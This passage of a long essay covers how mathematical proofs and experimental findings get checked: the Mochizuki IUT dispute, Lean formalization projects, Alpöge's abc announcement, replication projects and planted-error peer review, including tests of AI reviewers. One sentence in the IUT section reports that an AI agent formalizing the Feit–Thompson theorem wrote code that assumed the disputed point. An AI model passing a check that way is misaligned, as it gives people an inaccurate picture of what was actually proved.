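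Wiles first tried to fix the gap privately, then acknowledged it publicly in December. He brought in his former student Richard Taylor in January 1994. On 19 September he realised that an approach he had abandoned years earlier supplied what was missing. Two papers with the complete proof appeared in May 1995, not quite two years after the lectures. (Decades later, an AI system wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.)

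Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture resembles Mochizuki's case more closely. Perelman also worked alone for years and posted his work online without warning, in three papers from November 2002 to July 2003 totaling only 68 pages. The conjecture states that if every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, the space is topologically a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman used the Ricci flow equation, which smooths out a space's curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Sometimes the space pinches off, and he showed how to cut it there and continue the flow.

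Perelman's papers left out many details, and three teams took until the summer of 2006 to write them out, each in hundreds of pages. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting their notes online within a year of the first paper so that others could comment. They found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but could repair them all with Perelman's own methods. Perelman lectured and answered questions in the United States in the spring of 2003, then largely withdrew. He never submitted the papers to a journal. Mathematicians accepted his proof without a referee's approval, though most did not accept Mochizuki's, which had one.

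### Authors who doubted their own proofs

A critic can also be right that a proof fails without finding the faulty step. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that certain algebraic structures can describe every topological space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that the theorem was false because the structures fail to describe some quite simple spaces, but he could not say which step of the proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it did not apply, so Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson circulated his counterexample.

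Scholze and Stix's objection has the same form as Simpson's. They argue that Mochizuki's approach cannot give the inequality, and he replies that their argument doesn't apply to what he wrote. Simpson was right. That doesn't mean Scholze and Stix are, but it shows that an author's sincere confidence is weak evidence in such a dispute, even when the author is a Fields medallist.

Voevodsky was most alarmed by the wrong lemma in his other paper. Several groups had studied that paper in seminars from 1993 onward without noticing the error. He found it around 2000, while lecturing on the material, and was able to use a weaker lemma instead. He was also planning much more complicated work and did not see how anyone could check it. These concerns led him to proof assistants, and he spent much of the rest of his career developing new foundations for mathematics suited to them.

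Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about what they call liquid vector spaces. The theorem lets mathematicians apply algebraic methods to problems in analysis. In December 2020 Scholze challenged the users of proof assistants to check the proof. He wrote that the theorem might be his most important, that few people had looked at the details of the proof, and that he still had small doubts about it.

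Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the team that took up the challenge, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They worked from a blueprint that broke the proof into short lemmas and showed which lemmas depended on which others. A volunteer could pick a lemma and prove it in Lean without understanding the rest, and Scholze answered questions when someone got stuck. The team finished the part that worried him in about six months and the whole theorem in July 2022. He had been nervous once, about a subtle point concerning norms (measures of size) that a human reader would probably have missed, but it required only a small change. He said he had come to understand much better why the proof worked.

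### Two attempts to put IUT into Lean

After that success, people asked Commelin whether Lean should check IUT. He answered that it would make sense only if experts on the theory took part. Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician in Japan who had also been impressed by the experiment, began preparing such a project in autumn 2023. The ZEN Mathematics Center announced it on 31 March 2026 as LANA, short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Its five core members are Kato, Commelin, Topaz, Kedlaya and Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions alongside Mochizuki. About seven younger mathematicians work with them.

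By then the group had already worked seriously on IUT for a year and a half, with intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Hoshi's main task was to explain the theory to the others, especially how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. He said with regret that many of them still felt "some insurmountable wall" at that step. Topaz said that they had tried several approaches to one point and could now state it precisely enough for Lean, but could not get past it. Neither he nor Kato would say whether this was a gap in the proof or a limit of their understanding.

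On 17 July 2026, Project LANA released an interim report on its evaluation of IUT theory, the remaining issues and the connection with Scholze and Stix's objection, as ZEN University announced in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The report did not end the dispute, which Raw Story still described as unresolved in December.

Mochizuki's April 2026 progress report is much more optimistic. He and several colleagues, including Hoshi, have written Lean code for what he calls the final portion of the disputed step. He says the code records the logic "in a nonnegatable fashion". He mainly wants a record that other mathematicians cannot misread, rather than verification, since he considers the logic rather simple.

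The code covers very little so far. Mochizuki divides the work into five stages. Stage 1 is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, Stage 2 is the proof of Theorem 3.11, and the later stages cover the first two papers, the earlier literature and the numerical estimates. In April his group was early in Stage 1. To make that step easier to formalize, he has added an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. The existing code goes from this result to the corollary. He calls the code skeletal and says it needs more detail before he can release it publicly.

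A successful Lean check of such a skeleton means little if the code assumes the point in dispute, as one of the AI agents did while formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem. If Theorem 3.11.5 already contains the comparison that Scholze and Stix object to, the last step will be easy and the disagreement will move to the step before it. Mochizuki more or less expects this, since he writes that Stage 1, properly understood, shows that Stage 2 is the interesting part.

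Neither project has proved or refuted IUT, but LANA's difficulty counts against the proof. Its members were willing to be persuaded, had an expert teacher and spent far longer on the theory than Scholze and Stix did, yet they stopped at the same step.

### Why the dispute lasted

The unfamiliar language of Mochizuki's papers partly explains why experts could not settle his proof, at least in the early years. Richard Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow two decades before Perelman's papers, so several teams knew enough to start work on them straight away. Wiles also built on methods that Katz and the other referees could follow. In 2012, nobody outside Kyoto had that kind of background for Mochizuki's papers. But LANA's members later learned the language and still could not get past Corollary 3.12. Length does not explain the difficulty, because although Mochizuki's papers were much longer than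 Perelman's, group theorists accepted a classification thirty times as long as Mochizuki's papers.

Mochizuki has answered questions, writing hundreds of pages of explanation and spending a week with his two main critics. Perelman's readers soon understood his approach well enough to fill in missing steps themselves, so his withdrawal did little harm. But those who defend Corollary 3.12 have mostly worked closely with Mochizuki, and they have not yet managed to pass their understanding on to specialists elsewhere.

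Dividing the checking among more people helps when the difficulty is spread over many steps, as it was for Wiles's six referees and the liquid tensor volunteers. The difficulty in IUT is concentrated in one step, so additional readers would mostly get stuck there.

The most important difference is probably that Wiles and Katz agreed about what was missing. Once Wiles saw that he needed a bound on a certain group, everyone knew what would count as a repair. Mochizuki wants Scholze and Stix to prove that their simplification is legitimate, while they want him to show why the details they left out matter. A formal proof in Lean could end this deadlock without either side conceding, because whoever wrote it would have to define the copies and state any assumptions about them. But so far, only people who believe they understand the step could write that proof.

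### Alpöge's 41 statements

On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unnamed colleague had proved the abc conjecture, working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model, Claude. Less than three weeks earlier, he had presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the teams behind Lean and Mathlib certified the next day. The results announced on 7 December also include abc over number fields (systems that extend the fractions), Vojta's conjecture, effective versions of Roth's theorem and Mordell's conjecture, and a new proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis.

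Alpöge released 41 Lean files that state the results but do not prove them. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, explains that the word "sorry" stands in for each proof. Lean allows this so that users can work on one part of a project before finishing another. It can check that a statement followed by "sorry" is properly formed, but not that it is true. So as of 8 December nobody outside the project had checked a proof of abc, by hand or by machine. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) also notes that mathematicians still need to examine the results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that he expected proofs shortly, and Alpöge said that the work would "be out soon".

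His record with the Riemann hypothesis makes the announcement more credible than most. Seeing the statements early is also somewhat useful, because readers can already compare the formal version of abc with the usual one, which takes only a few lines. That comparison will be harder for other results on the list that depend on long chains of definitions, such as one about mixed Shimura varieties.

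Mathematicians also have good reasons not to announce theorems this way. In his 2025 report, Mochizuki quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should publicly claim new theorems only when they believe they can provide full details promptly. Otherwise they may discourage others from working on the problem. A delay of a few days between the claim and the details would do little harm, but anyone now working on abc has to decide whether to continue.

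Alpöge says the main difficulty was finding the right definition, after which "everything was ready". Mochizuki's theory also depends on new definitions, which are a large part of why so few people could judge it. If Lean accepts Alpöge's proofs, mathematicians will not have to master his definition to know that abc is true. They will still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, since a true conjecture can have a faulty proof. But few will have much reason to spend another year finding out.

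## How much published science held up when repeated

Everyone who argued about Mochizuki's proof could read all of it, but a psychologist who doubts a published experiment has only the published account, which can be accurate even if the finding is false. Since 2011, several large teams have repeated the work behind hundreds of published findings to measure the extent of the replication crisis. About half of the findings did not replicate, and in laboratory biology the share was more than half.

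### How false findings pass review

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to 50 people and a placebo to another 50, and the people on the drug do better. The difference could be due to luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and journals have long preferred to publish significant results.

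It is tempting to conclude that only 5% of significant findings are false. But that share also depends on how many of the hypotheses that scientists test are true, and on the power of their studies, which is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these in a formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true:

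PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one, α is the significance threshold, and β is the probability of missing a real effect, so 1 − β is the power.

Suppose scientists test 1,100 hypotheses and 100 of them are true, so R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 0.1. With a significance threshold (α) of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses will give significant results by chance. If the power is 0.8, 80 of the true ones will also give significant results. That makes 130 positive findings, and the share that are true (the PPV) is 62%. If the power is only 0.2, as can happen with small samples, there are 20 true findings and still 50 false ones, and the PPV falls to 29%. All of these studies could be honest and competent, and a referee might find nothing wrong with any of them.

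Low power also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the drug's true benefit is 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). With 50 people in each group, the observed difference must be about 0.4 or more to be significant. The study has roughly a one in six chance of finding a difference that large, and if it does, its estimate will be at least twice the true benefit.

Researchers can produce more false positives without lying. They can run several studies and write up only the one that worked, which is called selective reporting. They can also analyse the same data in different ways, such as by leaving out unusual participants, and keep whichever analysis gives a significant result. Five independent attempts at a 5% threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Analyses of the same data overlap, which lowers that figure, but researchers often have far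 more than five options. Experiments with planted errors show that referees miss many ordinary mistakes, and a paper that leaves out the failed attempts may contain no mistake for them to find.

Suppose that in the first example, with power at 0.8, researchers turn one in ten of their negative results into positive ones this way. That adds 2 true findings and 95 false ones, and the PPV drops from 62% to 36%. Larger samples would help only up to a point, because this kind of bias limits the PPV however small the other errors become, as Ioannidis (2007) points out in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*. Here the limit is 50%, because 100 of the 1,000 false hypotheses would still produce positive papers, as many as the 100 true ones.

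Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that science contains more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model weakened the evidence from every study so much that it partly built in the conclusion. Ioannidis replied that even without any bias, the PPV is probably below 50% for most research other than large or randomized studies. That estimate depends on R, however. If half of the tested hypotheses are true and the power is 0.8, the PPV is 94%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics also found his assumptions too pessimistic. Nobody had measured R, so the formula showed only that a field could be mostly wrong.

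Replication can measure the problem and also helps to solve it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated how much it helps. If scientists repeat the 130 positive findings from the first example, again with power of 0.8, about 64 true ones and two or three false ones will be significant again, so 96% of the findings that replicate are true. However, few findings may replicate. The paper cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Other researchers had studied 166 of the links three or more times, and only six of those replicated consistently.

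### Repeating experiments on people

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes the first large project, which took its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. The coordinators released only a few articles at a time so that teams could not search the whole pool for attractive targets. By default, each team repeated the last experiment in its article. The original authors commented on the plans and often supplied their materials. Between November 2011 and December 2014, 270 contributors completed 100 replications.

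Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 would have been statistically significant again, but only 35 were. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 effects were significant again, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals and got the original result again in 11 (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, 2016). Camerer told Retraction Watch that four of the others clearly failed and three were near misses (*More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds*, 2016). The team suggests two reasons why economics did better than psychology. Experimental economists pay participants substantial sums and never deceive them, which may make behaviour more consistent between laboratories.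 Their journals also started early to print the instructions given to participants, so other people could repeat the experiments. But 18 experiments are too few for a firm comparison with psychology.

Findings from the most prestigious general journals held up no better. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals, and 13 of the original findings held up.

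All of these projects were small or covered one kind of research. SCORE, a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, was much broader. It began in 2019 (Constructor University) and involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers held up. In roughly another 10%, the replication found a significant effect with a different pattern, such as the opposite direction. Economics had the lowest rate of the six fields, 43%, although this category included finance and studies of existing data as well as laboratory experiments. Education had the highest, 63%, but from only 13 papers.

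### Repeating experiments in the laboratory

Drug companies noticed the problem early because they spend money based on published biology. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark papers, mostly on cancer, and had succeeded with six, or 11%. Bayer had reported a success rate of about 25% the year before. These numbers alarmed people, but outsiders could do little with them. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) notes that the companies released very little information about which studies had failed or how they had repeated them.

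The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to do this in the open. It selected 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed only 50 of them, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, explain why:

- None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the authors for details.
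- The original data were publicly available for four experiments. When the team asked for the rest, it got no data at all for 131.
- For 61 experiments, the original authors either did not respond or gave no help. For 51 they were extremely helpful.
- The team dropped 83 experiments after its exchanges with the authors. Others fell away for lack of money or during peer review of the plans, which left 87.
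- The laboratories started 76 of these. In 51 the approved procedure did not work as written, and the team could fully make the necessary changes in only 21.

The obstacles were often mundane. One replication needed a plasmid, a ring of DNA, that the original authors had agreed to share. The team waited more than a year for the legal paperwork, then made the plasmid itself. In another replication, the cancer cells never took up enough of the gene the experiment depended on, even after the team tried new cells and got advice from the original authors. The team gave up as the costs rose.

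A replication took 197 weeks on average, from choosing the paper to acceptance of the results, and each completed experiment cost about $53,000. At that price, all 193 experiments would have cost more than $10 million.

The 50 experiments tested 158 separate effects. Where the original paper gave numbers, 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the null effects (findings that something made no difference) held up on at least three of five criteria. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported the basic precaution of blinding, which keeps the people measuring the outcome from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one reported assigning animals to groups at random.

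The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took a cheaper approach. It chose 60 experiments that used common methods and planned to repeat each in three Brazilian laboratories, for no more than about $1,300 per replication in materials and other direct costs. The laboratories did not know the original results. The initiative had a grant of about $275,000 and expected to finish in 2021, according to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*. The pandemic closed many of the laboratories, and the results first appeared in 2025. The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the outcomes then rejected 53, mostly because the laboratory had departed too far from the plan, used too few samples or counted them wrongly. Of the 45 experiments left with at least one valid replication, between 20% and 44% held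 up, depending on the criterion.

The table applies the most common criterion, a significant effect in the same direction, to all six projects.

| Project | Positive findings repeated | Share that recurred | Effect size compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 | 36% | 49% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 | 43% | 15% |
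| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 45 | 20% | 10% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 42% |

The projects measured effect sizes differently, so the last column is only a rough guide. In every row, though, the typical effect shrank by at least a third.

### What a failed replication shows

A replication can miss a real effect by chance. The projects used large samples to prevent this, but chose the sizes to detect the effect the original paper reported. A replication with a 92% chance of detecting the reported effect has only about a 40% chance if the true effect is half as large. If all 97 effects in the psychology project had been real but half the published size, about 38 would have replicated, close to the 35 that did.

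Counting significant results therefore can't distinguish a literature full of false findings from one full of exaggerated ones. The larger samples in the *Nature* and *Science* project let Camerer and colleagues estimate that real effects were about 71% of their published size. That reduction is too small to explain all the failures, so some of the original findings were exaggerated and others were false.

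A second objection is that effects vary with the setting. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what caused the original effect, which may be unknown.

Few replications found larger effects than the originals, though many should have if differences in setting were the main explanation. In cancer biology, 94 of 97 positive effects with numerical results were smaller the second time. The original researchers may have adjusted their conditions until the effect appeared, so that almost any change would weaken it, but then the finding is much narrower than the paper claimed. The Brazilian project could test the role of setting more directly because several laboratories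 repeated the same experiment. Their results varied a good deal, so the setting does matter, but they differed more from the original result than from each other.

Scientists also tend to notice differences in setting only after seeing the result. For one cancer replication, the team could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed similar ones. Reviewers approved the plan without raising concerns about the substitutes. When the effect failed to appear, reviewers suggested the cell lines as the reason and wanted to label the result inconclusive. They may have been right, but finding out would require another experiment.

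Replication teams make mistakes too. After posting its first results, the Brazilian team found errors in how it had compiled the data and had to revise 26 replications. Experts also disagree about what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria to the SCORE replications and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling each original result with its replication, a method that carries over any bias in the original.

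Given these objections, one failed replication does not refute a finding, and "half of science is false" is not a measured result. Still, the objections don't show that the literature as a whole is reliable. Bad luck and unfamiliar settings can explain some of the failures, but not why published effects were so consistently too large.

### Asking scientists to predict the result

Because replications are slow and expensive, several teams tested whether scientists could predict which findings would replicate. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out only if a particular study replicates. If a share that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively think the study has about a 70% chance of replicating.

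The 97 traders in the economics project were too optimistic. Their average market price implied that 75% of the studies would replicate, and their average forecast in an earlier survey was 71%, but only 61% did. Traders were better at telling strong studies from weak ones, especially in the *Nature* and *Science* project. Gordon and Pfeiffer's *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pooled the forecasts from four projects. Gordon and colleagues published the full analysis in 2021. The markets were right about 73% of 103 findings, compared with about half for guessing, and simple surveys did almost as well as the markets.

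An even easier check is to look at the original p-value. In the economics project, seven of the eight studies with a p-value below 0.01 replicated, but only four of the other ten did. The Open Science Collaboration likewise found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the expertise of the original or replication team.

Forecasting costs very little by comparison. The Brazilian project gave 57 researchers $50 each in vouchers to bet on its experiments, less than $3,000 in all. In a survey, they and a few others overestimated how many experiments would replicate, and their predictions were only moderately correlated with the results. Intuition may be a worse guide to which results will replicate in laboratory biology than in psychology, where even lay people predict better than chance.

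Forecasts that are right 73% of the time are useful for choosing which studies to repeat, but they are not accurate enough to replace the replications. Prediction markets also need some replications, because without them nobody can settle the bets or check the forecasters' accuracy.

Another check that takes little work is to rerun the original analysis on the original data. This catches errors in calculation but cannot show that a finding is true. Camerer and colleagues mention two such attempts for papers in a journal of monetary economics, which reproduced only 13% and 23% of the results even when data and code were easy to obtain. In cancer biology, this check was hardly ever possible because the data were not available.

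### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Repeating a study deals with false findings after publication, while preregistration is meant to prevent some of them. Researchers post their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public registry before they collect data. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which analyses were added later and trust them less.

For a Registered Report, the journal also sends the plan to referees before the study begins and, if they approve it, commits to publishing the result whatever it is. The researchers then have much less reason to search for a significant result, and the referees can correct the design while it can still be changed. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues.

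One study compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers from the same journals. The main result was negative in 56% of the Registered Reports but in only 4% of the ordinary papers. Part of the difference may come from the choice of topics, since researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. But 4% is implausibly low in any case, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with a power of 0.8 would miss the effect 20% of the time. In another comparison, reviewers rated Registered Reports higher than ordinary papers on rigour and quality, and at least slightly higher on all 19 measures, including creativity. That study was also observational, so more careful researchers may have chosen the format more often.

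The cancer biology project used Registered Reports for its own replications, and the journal accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies, whether or not the original finding had held up. So the format gets negative results published. There is much less evidence that positive findings in Registered Reports are more likely to be true. The SCORE papers can't show whether they are, because they date from 2009 to 2018, mostly before these practices spread. Their replication rate did not change significantly over those years.

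Preregistration also suits some fields better than others. A psychologist can usually specify a questionnaire and its analysis in advance. Experiments on cells and mice are less predictable, and the Brazilian laboratories departed from their registered plans in 95% of replications. The team now thinks biologists should register a plan only after a pilot experiment has shown that the method works.

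### Why these errors lasted

Mathematicians find some errors when they build on earlier results, as happened with Goldston and Yildirim's work on primes, but this works much less well in an experimental science. When a biologist builds on a false finding, the experiment fails, but a contaminated sample or a student's mistake could equally be the cause. Journals seldom publish such failures, so the next laboratory builds on the same false finding. In a survey that Errington, Mathur and colleagues cite, more than 75% of the biologists who responded had failed to replicate a result from another laboratory. Many people therefore knew privately of individual failures long before the replication projects.

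The errors also had a common direction. The mistakes that Axiom found in the classification of finite simple groups left the list of groups unchanged, but in experimental science, selecting significant results inflates nearly every published estimate. Averaging a hundred such papers doesn't cancel the errors, and a literature review can make a false finding look better established than any single study did. But because the errors share a direction, readers can allow for them. Someone who halves every effect in a psychology journal will be closer to the truth on average, though still badly wrong about many individual findings.

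Hardly anyone had an incentive to look for these errors. Errington, Denis and colleagues describe checking other people's results as "unrewarded, unnecessarily difficult, and potentially career damaging". The psychologist Brian Nosek said volunteers on the 2015 project would receive "little individual credit", according to The Psychologist. A mathematician who finds a gap in a famous proof can at least expect some credit. Large-scale replication began only when outside funders supported it, including a private foundation for the psychology project and DARPA for SCORE.

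None of these projects tried to clear the backlog of unchecked findings. SCORE drew its 164 papers from a pool of nearly 3,900, itself a sample from 62 journals, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Samples like this give scientists a fair idea of how far to trust an average paper in these fields. To judge a particular finding that nobody has repeated, they can look at the p-value and sample size and ask colleagues for their opinion, but the odds that it would hold up often remain close to even.

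## How many errors reviewers catch in experiments

The replication projects measured how often published findings failed to replicate, but not how many mistakes referees had caught or missed before publication. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which errors a paper contains, so researchers usually put known errors into a paper, send it to referees and count how many they report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

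In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported a test of referees at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They made up a report of a migraine drug trial with ten major errors in it, and 203 referees reviewed it. On average the referees found about a third of the major errors. Two thirds of the referees did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published a similar test the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. The test also covered two popular reforms, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither helped reviewers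 find more weaknesses, and the group averages all lay between 1.7 and 2.1.

In the largest test, a trial of reviewer training, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent *BMJ* reviewers three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors, over about a year (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). About 600 reviewers took part, with between 418 and 522 for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

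After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-study package. On the second paper, these groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, against 2.13 for reviewers with no training. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four training trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a good deal between trials. A day of training may be too short. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people with long training in epidemiology or statistics write better reviews.

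### What the counts leave out

Some reviewers probably noticed more than they wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, now a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a *BMJ* test that used a paper with eight errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the editors never asked. Counting errors makes such a reviewer look careless, even though the report gave an editor enough information to reject the paper.

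But stopping early can't explain most of the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop, yet in the training trial they found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed that it assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of the rest. Even among the more diligent reviewers, who stayed in the trial after the first paper, 30% had not recommended rejecting it.

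Reviewers may also behave differently in a test. Those in the training trial knew about it and were unpaid, so they might have tried less hard than usual, or harder because someone was watching. A few found the original published article, realised that their copy had been altered and looked harder for errors. In the 1998 *BMJ* test, the group that did not know about the experiment performed about as well as the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only about 44 reports per group, the test could have missed a modest difference.

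It is harder to know whether planted errors resemble real ones. An experimenter has to think of an error to plant it, whereas a real error is one the author overlooked or believed. An experimenter probably wouldn't invent anything like the false step in Walter's proof, which stood for forty years. Planted errors may also clash with the rest of the paper and so be easier to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the genuine deficiencies in reports of randomised trials. This is lower than the figures for planted errors, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the deficiencies were in how the trials had been reported.

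### How many wrong results get through

Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 results are wrong. A checker who catches 70% of the wrong ones lets 90 through. If the checker also accepts all 700 correct results, 90 of the 790 accepted results, or 11%, are wrong. A checker who catches only 30% lets 210 wrong results through, and the share rises to 23%.

In general, let e be the share of results that are wrong before checking, and d the share of wrong results that the checker catches. Then e(1 − d) of all results are wrong but accepted, and 1 − e are correct and accepted, so

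share of accepted results that are wrong = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + 1 − e)

| Wrong before checking (e) | No checking | d = 0.3 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 31% | 7% |

The quality of the submitted results matters as much as the quality of the checking. If careless use of AI doubled the share of wrong results from 30% to 60%, and reviewers caught 70% of the wrong ones, about 30% of accepted results would still be wrong. That is about the same share as if the field had stayed at 30% and checked nothing.

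The detection rates from the medical experiments can't be used directly as d, because they are measured per error and d is per wrong result. On the second paper in the training trial, untrained reviewers found 24% of the major errors, but 76% of the reviewers recommended rejection. A reviewer has nine chances to find a reason to reject a paper with nine major errors, but only one chance with a proof that has one false step. A d of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable guess for a single reviewer and a single serious flaw, but too low for papers with many serious flaws.

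Journals can also use more than one referee. If three referees each had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, independently of one another, together they would catch 66%. If 30% of submitted results were wrong, 13% of accepted ones would be wrong, which is nearly as good as with one referee who caught 70% of flaws. The benefit would be smaller if the referees tended to miss the same flaws.

### Two committees, one paper

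NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice tested how often independent reviewers agree. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In the 2021 experiment, two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). This matches Leike's figure of 77% agreement. Random decisions would have produced about 35% disagreement. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

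Submissions grew from 1,678 to 9,122 between the two experiments, but decisions did not become noticeably less consistent. NeurIPS recruited more reviewers to keep up and had more than 8,000 by 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using reviews from ICLR, another AI conference, and finds about the same level of disagreement for 2021.

Most of the disagreement was about how good the papers were. Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After removing harshness, they found that personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. In 2021, the organisers asked the people in charge of the split decisions to explain them, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

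In some cases, however, one committee had found a wrong proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. The 2021 organisers normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. They rejected four papers on these grounds, including one that the approving committee had selected for special attention. The two committees had made 401 acceptances between them, so at least 1% of those acceptances went to papers with a fatal flaw. The true share must be higher if both committees missed some flaws. If each committee catches only 30% of them, the share would be about 3%, although four cases are too few for a good estimate.

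Agreement between committees wouldn't prove they were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and learn nothing about quality.

### AI reviewers

In 2026, three groups planted errors in papers and gave them to AI systems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) altered ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that the AI models soon reached the top of the scale, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors in the final set and the worst found 30. As in any such test, these scores depend partly on how difficult the errors were.

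Together, the systems found 93 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors kept only the analysis that worked.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested AI review systems on papers from eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics, that contained planted errors. Their best system, which reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary, found 71.6% of the errors. The same AI model found 59.8% when it read the whole paper with a single prompt. Across six models, the passage-by-passage system found between 33% and 71.6% of the errors. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the results, the share found rose to 83.3%.

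Pooling helped, but the six models together still missed 17% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have missed fewer than 1%. Some errors were presumably hard for every model, and models trained on similar text may miss the same kinds of errors. Adding more AI reviewers therefore brings diminishing returns quite soon.

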